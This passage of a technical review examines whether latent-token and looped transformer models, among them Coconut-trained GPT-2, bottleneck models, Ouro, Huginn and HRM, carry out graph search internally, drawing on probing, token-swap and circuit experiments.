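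| Layers | 12 | 2 |
| Input | English sentences, with names split into several tokens | One token per node and a marker for each edge |
| Solution length | 3 to 6 hops | 3 or 4 hops |
| Training problems | 17,886 | 14,785 |
| Target after i latent tokens | All remaining steps and the answer | The i-th node only |
| Latent tokens before the answer | Always six | One per hop |

The difference in training target may matter as much as the starting weights. Fine-tuned GPT-2 has to produce the final answer at every stage, so it can learn from the start to get from the question to the answer without the intermediate steps. The two-layer model first learns to move one hop at a time, and it trains on the answer only after its latent tokens already encode a search frontier.

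Cui and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 became highly sensitive to noise in its latent tokens when its training used a loss on the next step only and included some examples from earlier stages. The two-layer model's training also has both features, with about a tenth of its examples coming from earlier stages. This similarity supports the same conclusion, but only weakly, because the noise probably also disrupted the form of GPT-2's answers.

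Researchers could isolate the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning GPT-2 on the symbolic graphs with the node-by-node target, and training a twelve-layer network from random weights with the same data and target. If only the network trained from scratch searched, pretraining would be the likely reason that fine-tuned models don't. If both searched, the usual Coconut targets or the English input would be the more likely reason.

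### Five versions of one small network

Cheng and Zhang avoided several of these differences. The five models they tested for degree cues were all trained from scratch, with the same design, data and number of training steps. Each has four layers, 256 dimensions and four attention heads per layer. Three are the direct, chain-of-thought and pause-token models, and the other two use latent tokens. The full-latent model can still read the question when it answers, but the bottleneck model cannot.

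After producing its six latent vectors, the bottleneck model starts again with only those vectors as input and writes the answer. The vectors must therefore contain everything the answer requires, including the name of the root, which the answer sentence states.

Neither latent version is trained on written solutions or in stages. The error in the answer propagates back through all six latent tokens, and nothing specifies what each should contain. When Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 with Coconut but without stages, it did no better than a no-CoT model. Cheng and Zhang's models were smaller, but they were trained from random weights on 22 times as many problems. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor made the stages unnecessary.

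On new problems of three to six hops, both latent versions were almost perfect and the pause-token model was nearly as accurate. The chain-of-thought model was also highly accurate, though less so on longer paths. The direct model did worst, and its results varied most between training runs.

The models differed much more on paths of seven to twelve hops, which none had seen in training. The bottleneck model did best, with the full-latent model slightly behind, and both were clearly better than the pause-token and direct models. Chain of thought came last, although it was the only version trained on step-by-step solutions. It relies on degree cues to pick its first step, and it has to write a longer solution than it ever did in training, a difficulty the other versions don't face.

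The latent models still produced only six latent tokens for these problems, so a search would have to advance about two hops per token to cover twelve hops. That is possible in principle, because each latent token passes through four layers.

### Matching latent tokens to frontiers

Cheng and Zhang tested whether the latent tokens follow a search by comparing pairs of problems. If the third latent token represents the frontier at depth four, for example, two problems with similar frontiers at that depth should have similar third latent tokens. For each pair, they measured how much the frontiers differed and how much the latent tokens differed, then calculated the rank correlation between the two measures. This method, representational similarity analysis, doesn't require the frontier to correspond to any word in the vocabulary, so it avoids a weakness of vocabulary projection.

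They then summarised whether deeper frontiers match later latent tokens. For each depth, they ranked the latent tokens by how well they match the frontier, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and computed

diagonality = (S(forward) − S(fixed)) / (S(best) − S(fixed))

S(best) adds up the highest rank at each depth. S(fixed) is the highest total for any single latent token across all depths. S(forward) is the highest total when the choice of latent token can stay the same or move later as depth increases, but never earlier. A diagonality of one means the best match never moves backwards as the frontier gets deeper. Zero means allowing the match to move forward does no better than using the same latent token throughout.

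The bottleneck model had the highest and most consistent diagonality, followed by the full-latent model. These two led the other versions most clearly on longer paths. The direct and pause-token models showed almost no progression. The chain-of-thought model showed some, as we would expect from a model that writes one step after another. Cheng and Zhang also checked whether any version searched backwards from the two candidates and found no consistent sign of it.

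Diagonality measures only the order of the matches, not how strong they are. It also doesn't easily distinguish a parallel search from one that follows a single path, because the frontier at each depth includes the node on the path to the answer. A latent token that encoded only that node would still partly match the frontier. The inner products in the two-layer model are more direct evidence of several branches, because they cover frontier nodes as a group.

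### Moving latent tokens between graphs

The strongest evidence that the latent tokens encode a search comes from an experiment that replaced them one at a time. Cheng and Zhang used pairs of graphs that differ in only two edges. Suppose the original graph again contains the chains r→b→d→e and x→w→z→y, and the question asks whether r leads to e or y. The partner graph replaces b→d and w→z with b→z and w→d, which changes the answer from e to y.

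While the model works on the original graph, the researchers replace its latent token at one step with the one from the partner graph. The model can still read the original edges and computes all later latent tokens itself. If the search has not crossed the second edge, both versions of the latent token contain b, so the model follows b→d and answers e as before. If the search has crossed that edge, the new latent token contains z instead of d, so the model follows z→y in the original graph and answers y.

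If the search advances step by step, replacing an early latent token should change the answer only when the swapped edges are near the root. For edges further away, only replacing later tokens should change it. If the model had already found the answer while reading the question, replacing the first latent token could change the answer wherever the swapped edges were.

The bottleneck model clearly showed the pattern of a step-by-step search. The pattern was less clear in the full-latent model and absent in the pause-token model. This pattern is evidence that the content of one latent token determines what the next ones contain and, through them, the answer. Such evidence is missing for fine-tuned GPT-2.

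Cheng and Zhang call the procedure a "soft" loop because one latent token can advance the search by more than one hop. They also tested the models with five and seven latent tokens instead of six. On the longer paths, the bottleneck model stayed about as accurate, while the full-latent model was sensitive to losing a token and the pause-token model was sensitive to gaining one. If the bottleneck model needed exactly one latent token per hop, its accuracy would have fallen more.

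### The circuit that advances the search

Cheng and Zhang next looked for the parts of the bottleneck model that carry out the search. Each of the model's four layers has four attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 20 components. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its average over a set of eight-hop problems. They kept a replacement only if the reduced network chose the same candidate as the full one in at least 90% of cases and reproduced most of the variation in how strongly the full model preferred one candidate (R² of at least 0.8).

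Eight components remained when no further replacement met these conditions. With only these eight, the network agreed with the full model in 91.9% of cases, with an R² of 0.837. On other problems of seven to twelve hops, agreement was 90.9%. It fell to 52.7% when the researchers disabled the eight components and kept the other twelve, and it was 55.8% for eight components chosen at random. Both figures are close to the 50% expected by chance with two candidates.

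The reduced network also preserves the effect of replacing latent tokens. On eight-hop graph pairs whose edges differ at depth four, replacing the most influential latent token increased the share of answers that matched the partner graph by 69.9 percentage points in the full model and 63.9 in the reduced one. In random circuits of the same size, the effect largely disappeared.

This applies only to the updates from one latent token to the next. The network still uses all its components to read the question and write the answer, so the eight components do not perform the whole task on their own.

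The first attention head in the last layer looks up edges. In a sentence of the form "b is a d", changing b affects the answer mainly through the head's keys, which determine where it attends, while changing d affects the answer mainly through the head's values, which are the content it copies. The head therefore finds an edge by its source and retrieves its target. The second-layer head in the theoretical construction uses keys and values the same way by design, whereas this network learned to do so in training.

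The MLP in the last layer helps turn the result into the next latent token. Cheng and Zhang studied this in the update from the second latent token to the third. They replaced the edge-reading head's output with what it would have produced if the question had been about the root of the other chain. This shifted both the next lookup and the final answer towards the other chain, but much less when they held the MLP's output fixed. Changing only the MLP's output had almost no effect. They describe the MLP as a filter that works with the residual stream, the running vector to which each component adds its output, to select information for the next step.

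In the hand-built network, the MLP removes weak traces of unreached nodes and gives the reached nodes equal weight. The trained MLP acts at a similar point in the process, but these experiments do not show that it performs the same operation.

Three heads in the last layer, including the edge-reading head, also compare the search with the two candidates. The model's preference for the correct candidate weakened when Cheng and Zhang replaced the heads' queries with those from a search that began at the other root. It also weakened when they replaced the candidate keys with those from a graph in which the candidates had swapped places. When they made both changes, the preference returned. The model thus relies on a match between the current latent token and its information about each candidate's place in the graph.

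The candidates come after the graph in the question, so the model can collect some of the edges that lead to them before it produces any latent tokens. The search would then only have to reach a node near the right candidate, which may help explain how six latent tokens can cover up to twelve hops. Cheng and Zhang found no backward search in the latent tokens, but their analysis did not include the candidates' positions in the question.

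The circuit is not very reliable on some tests. In one analysis of the heads, Cheng and Zhang tested the reduced network on 96 pairs of graphs with opposite answers. It got both graphs right in only 43 pairs, compared with about 24 expected from guessing.

### Why hiding the question favours search

The two latent models differ only in what they can read when they answer, but the bottleneck model shows the step-by-step pattern much more clearly. The full-latent model can read the question directly when it answers, and training can reduce the loss by improving that route, so the latent tokens need to supply only part of the information. In the bottleneck model, every correction to the answer has to pass back through the latent tokens, so training favors useful latent tokens more strongly.

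A bottleneck doesn't force the model to search. The model could work out the answer while reading the question, store it in the first latent token and copy it from there, much as fine-tuned GPT-2 appears to do. It could also count the edges at each candidate and store the result. The network's small depth probably makes the first option harder, since four layers that each follow one edge can't cover a six-hop path in a single pass. Cheng and Zhang did not vary the network's depth, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the bottleneck alone.

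Their results also leave some doubt about how many branches the search keeps open. The degree cue that remains in the long test graphs could let a model avoid the side branches, although the latent models largely ignored such cues in the matched pairs. Replacing a latent token shows that the search moves along the path, but not that it follows other branches at the same time. A stronger test would remove a wrong branch from a latent token, or add one, and check whether the next latent token contains the nodes that branch leads to.

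The two-layer results are fairly secure because they come from several sets of training runs by two groups. The eight-component circuit comes from one version of a small network on artificial graphs, and Cheng and Zhang leave open whether anything similar would appear in larger pretrained models or on more natural problems. They also did not test looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly.

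## Models that loop their layers

A looped transformer, also called a depth-recurrent transformer, passes the hidden states at all positions through the same layers several times before it produces a word. Running a two-layer block eight times gives sixteen layers of computation with only two layers of weights, and it doesn't lengthen the input. Coconut adds latent tokens to the end of the sequence, whereas a looped model updates the hidden state at every word of the question.

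### One vector for every position

Xu and Sato write the two designs as update rules, where TF is the transformer and x is the question:

Coconut: h(k+1) = TF(x, h(k))

Looped: f(k+1) = TF(f(k))

Under the first rule, the question stays fixed and each step produces one new vector. Under the second, f contains a vector for every position, and each loop recomputes all of them.

This suits graph problems because the search no longer has to fit into one vector. The position for node b only needs to record whether the search has reached b. In each loop, every position can check the nodes whose edges lead to it. In the example graph, the model would mark a and b in the first loop, c and d in the second and e in the third. It could also double its reach with every loop by using path merging, the faster method that Saparov and colleagues found in ordinary transformers. A looped model can reuse the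 same layer for each merge, while an ordinary transformer needs another layer.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which presents the Ouro models, proves that one looped layer with a single attention head can solve reachability this way. The number of loops grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, and each position needs a vector with twice as many dimensions as there are nodes. Like the theorems on Coconut, this is an expressivity result.

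A model that loops its layers can search in parallel without superposition in one vector, because it can spread the search over the whole question. A probe of the final position alone could therefore miss the search.

### Loops compared with written steps

Xu and Sato trained small looped and chain-of-thought models from scratch on four tasks that allow parallel work. In the graph task, the model reads a list of nodes and undirected edges and decides whether a path connects two given nodes. The random graphs average about 1.7 edges at each node, and about half of the pairs are connected. Both models have one layer, 256 dimensions and four attention heads. The chain-of-thought model learned from complete traces of a breadth-first search, including dead ends, so this comparison is fairer than those on ProsQA, where the written solutions contain only a correct path.

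| | Graph connectivity | Products in a group | Arithmetic expressions | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem size | 32 | 64 | 32 looped, 16 written | 32 looped, 16 written |
| 2 loops | 80.8% | 0.8% | 43.7% | 57.3% |
| 4 loops | 95.8% | 0.8% | 99.4% | 72.9% |
| 6 loops | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 86.2% |
| 8 loops | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| 8 written steps | 81.0% | 0.8% | 47.3% | 76.5% |
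| 16 written steps | 81.4% | 0.8% | 47.6% | 80.9% |
| 32 written steps | 88.2% | 100.0% | 48.2% | 87.5% |
| 64 written steps | 100.0% | 100.0% | 82.5% | 94.8% |

In the group task, the model computes the running product of a sequence of elements, such as reorderings of five objects. Edit distance is the fewest changes needed to turn one string into another. On these two tasks and on connectivity, a model with eight loops matched or nearly matched one that wrote out 64 steps. On arithmetic, the looped model did better, even though its expressions were longer.

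In graphs this sparse, about a third of random pairs include a node with no edges. A model could score roughly 80% on connectivity by answering "not connected" for those pairs and "connected" for the rest. Six loops clearly improved on this rule, but two loops and 16 written steps, which both scored about 81%, did not.

Xu and Sato also found that the number of loops needed for high accuracy grows only logarithmically with the size of the graph. We would expect this from a model that doubles its reach in each loop, but a search that advances one hop per loop would produce a similar curve, because distances in random graphs of this kind also grow logarithmically. They measured only accuracy and did not examine the hidden states to find out which method the model had learned.

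### A looped model that connects all nodes at once

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, worked out what a simplified looped model learns on a similar task. The model has to decide, for every pair of nodes in an undirected graph, whether a path connects them. It has one attention layer without a softmax or an MLP, and its hidden state H is a table with a row and a column for every node. Under symmetric starting weights and training data, they proved that the state after t loops is

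H(t) = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E)

P is a table that spreads weight from each node to its neighbours, and E is a table whose N² entries all equal 1/N. Training adjusts a single number, γ. Each loop cubes the current power of P, which triples the number of spreading steps, from one to 3, 9 and then 27, for all nodes at the same time. If γ is below one, each loop also weakens the graph's structure and brings the result closer to the uniform table E.

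In one experiment, Yang and colleagues used three loops to train the block on eight separate paths of four nodes, then tested it on two separate paths of 16 nodes. With six loops, it got every pair of nodes right. With too few loops, it missed connections between distant nodes, and with too many, it reported false connections between the two paths. Three loops allow 27 spreading steps, more than the 15 hops in a test path, but after those steps very little weight has reached the far end.

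This is parallel computation on a graph in a trained model, with a known mechanism and a test on longer paths. However, the model's design left little room for training to produce a method that relies on surface cues or searches along one path, because the input is already a table of neighbours and the layer can do little except multiply such tables together.

### What each loop does on a single path

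Three groups have looked inside less restricted looped models, on tasks where every step has exactly one successor. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained a two-layer block to follow eight arrows from a start node, using either eight or six loops. They trained it only on the final node, then read out a prediction after every loop. In the eight-loop model, some readouts moved mainly one node per loop and others mainly two. The six-loop model advanced at irregular speeds. Once a model reached the target, it stayed there in further loops.

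They then froze the six-loop model and trained a linear map that changes the hidden state just before one extra loop. That loop moved one node further in 48.2% of cases without the map and 99.6% with it. A different map made the same layers move two nodes in 98.2% of cases. The state that enters a loop therefore helps determine what the loop does.

To see how, Wu, Hu and Zhang copied attention patterns from runs with the map into runs without it. In the small models, this raised one-hop accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%. They repeated the experiment on Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, after lightly fine-tuning it on stories in which people pass a letter along. The model answered 248 of 256 eight-step questions correctly with the copied patterns alone, 251 with the full map, and none without either.

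*Inside the Loop* (2026) describes a similar progression in a two-layer block that runs 16 times and follows arrows for 12 hops. Probes could identify all 12 nodes. The second node was clearest after loop 4 and the twelfth after loop 16. Nodes on the backward route were hard to identify. But in one training run on eight-hop problems, the probes could not identify hops two to seven although the model answered 99% of first queries correctly, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a looped model skipped the intermediate steps.

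How much of a problem a looped model solves per loop depends on its training. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026), looped models learned to compute running products in two mathematical groups, and the solved part of the sequence grew by a constant number of positions per loop. That number was close to the minimum needed to finish within the loops allowed in training. These experiments are good evidence that each loop builds on earlier ones, but they don't test whether a model keeps several branches open, because the tasks have no branches.

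### Whether the Hierarchical Reasoning Model guesses

Sudoku does force a solver to deal with alternatives, and it is the main test for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). HRM has 27 million parameters. It reads a grid and outputs a completed one, and is not a language model. For each cell, it keeps a low-level vector that it updates several times per cycle and a high-level vector that it updates once per cycle. A few cycles make up a segment, and HRM can run up to 16 segments on a puzzle.

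Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked HRM's error across segments on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles. Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly. On a single puzzle, it usually dropped early, stayed level for many segments, and then either fell suddenly to zero or never reached it. A two-dimensional projection of the hidden states showed that they stayed near one point while the error was level. Some of these points were false solutions that the state returned to when it started nearby. HRM could fail even on a puzzle with one empty cell.

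They conclude that HRM guesses, meaning that it settles on the first stable state it reaches, whether or not that state is correct. More attempts should therefore raise accuracy, and a majority vote over each puzzle and nine extra copies with the digits relabelled raised it from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding easier puzzles to the training data and including votes from ten saved versions of the model raised it to 96.9%.

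A sudden solution does not by itself rule out search, because a solver that tries one hypothesis after another also shows no progress until it finds the right one. The lingering is better evidence of guessing, because a solver searching this way should keep moving between candidates. Neither pattern suggests that HRM works on several complete solutions at once, although it could still hold several possible digits for individual cells.

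Some evidence of that comes from the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a relative of HRM with a single module. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports that one version failed on 469 of 1,000 Sudokus. A conventional backtracking program that chose among the model's four most likely digits for each blank cell solved 223 of the failures. It helped little when limited to two or three digits per cell. The model's output thus contained useful alternatives, but the program did the search, and four of nine digits per cell is a lot to allow.

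In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tested which of HRM's states the answer depends on. Erasing the high-level state at every segment lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 points, and freezing it near the start lowered it by 9.1 points. Freezing the low-level state had almost no effect. They describe HRM as gradually refining one solution, which seems to contradict Ren and Liu. But they tracked averages across puzzles, which would also look smooth if HRM solved each puzzle suddenly but at different segments.

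Rodrigues and Kang used probes to predict whether a cell broke a Sudoku rule, with about 88% accuracy. Removing the directions the probes used changed the model's answers no more than removing random directions did. As with Coconut, researchers can read information from the state that the model may not use.

### Mazes

Mazes are closer to ProsQA because a wrong turn leads to a dead end. On 30 × 30 mazes, Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM forms most of its route in the first segment and changes it little afterwards. Replacing the low-level state from the fifth segment onward with one from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, so the route depends on that state. They did not test whether HRM extends several branches at once while forming the route.

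In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) added noise to one maze cell at a time and measured where the hidden states changed. In the high-level state, about 37% of the change in HRM and 58% in TRM stayed within one step along the path, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. Repeated cycles can carry these local changes further. Both a parallel search in which each cell responds to its neighbours and a model that extends a single route would produce this pattern.

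The best evidence of parallel work on mazes comes from older recurrent networks that are not language models. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) shows one example in which a network's output contains two routes after four iterations and only the correct one after seven. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) compares a network called DT-Net with dead-end filling, a method that repeatedly closes cells with only one way out until only the solution is left. The two gave the same output on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including the same mistakes. They may match this closely only when the start is itself a dead end.

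*NeuralSolver* (2024) includes images of another network's internal changes, which also appear to move inward from many dead ends at once. If so, the network is processing branches in parallel by eliminating them. Breadth-first search instead extends branches outward from the start, so a test only for an advancing frontier would miss this elimination.

### Huginn and the largest models tested

Huginn is a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers that turn the result into words. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave it arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and had it answer immediately, and it got only 19% right. They selected 67 problems that Huginn solved whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They then used vocabulary projection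 to rank both digits after each of 16 loops.

If Huginn calculated the intermediate result first, that digit should have risen in the ranking before the answer. Instead, both rose together in the early loops, and the answer generally ranked higher. In most problems the two briefly swapped places around the sixth loop, and Lu and colleagues don't explain why. The readings also depended heavily on the method. Projecting the state at the block's last layer directly gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while passing it through the closing layers before projecting gave digits.

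Adding loops only slightly improved Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K when it wrote no steps. Accuracy rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and was 4.6% with 256. When Huginn wrote out its steps, accuracy was 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under lenient scoring. These experiments test whether Huginn calculates in stages and whether later loops help, not whether it searches in parallel.

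Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, describe Huginn as searching. They gave it 260 four-choice questions and recorded the probability of each option after each of 30 loops. The options were about equally likely at first. Then one became the most likely, and in 32% of cases Huginn later switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases. The model also took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

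An even spread over four listed options may only mean that the model has not worked out the answer yet. Cui and Ye also averaged over 25 random orders of the options, so an early preference for whichever option came first would average out to an even spread. A switch from one favourite to another is closer to revising a guess than to advancing several branches together. Cui and Ye did not alter the hidden states to test whether the early alternatives affect the final answer.

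*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) follows two models, Huginn and a Llama model converted to loop its layers, through 128 repetitions of the loop. It finds that the attention layers go through the same stages in each repetition. This finding describes how the layers divide their work, not whether the models search.

None of these studies of Huginn, Ouro or HRM tests whether several branches of a graph advance in the same loop. To test this, researchers could adapt Cheng and Zhang's method of moving latent tokens between graphs. They could replace the states at the nodes of one branch and check which nodes change in the next loop.

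The largest latent reasoning model that researchers have checked for an advancing frontier on a graph is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion parameters and which Aswal and colleagues fine-tuned on ProsQA. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed latent tokens on the same task in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, but they swapped latent tokens only on exam questions, which have no graph to search.
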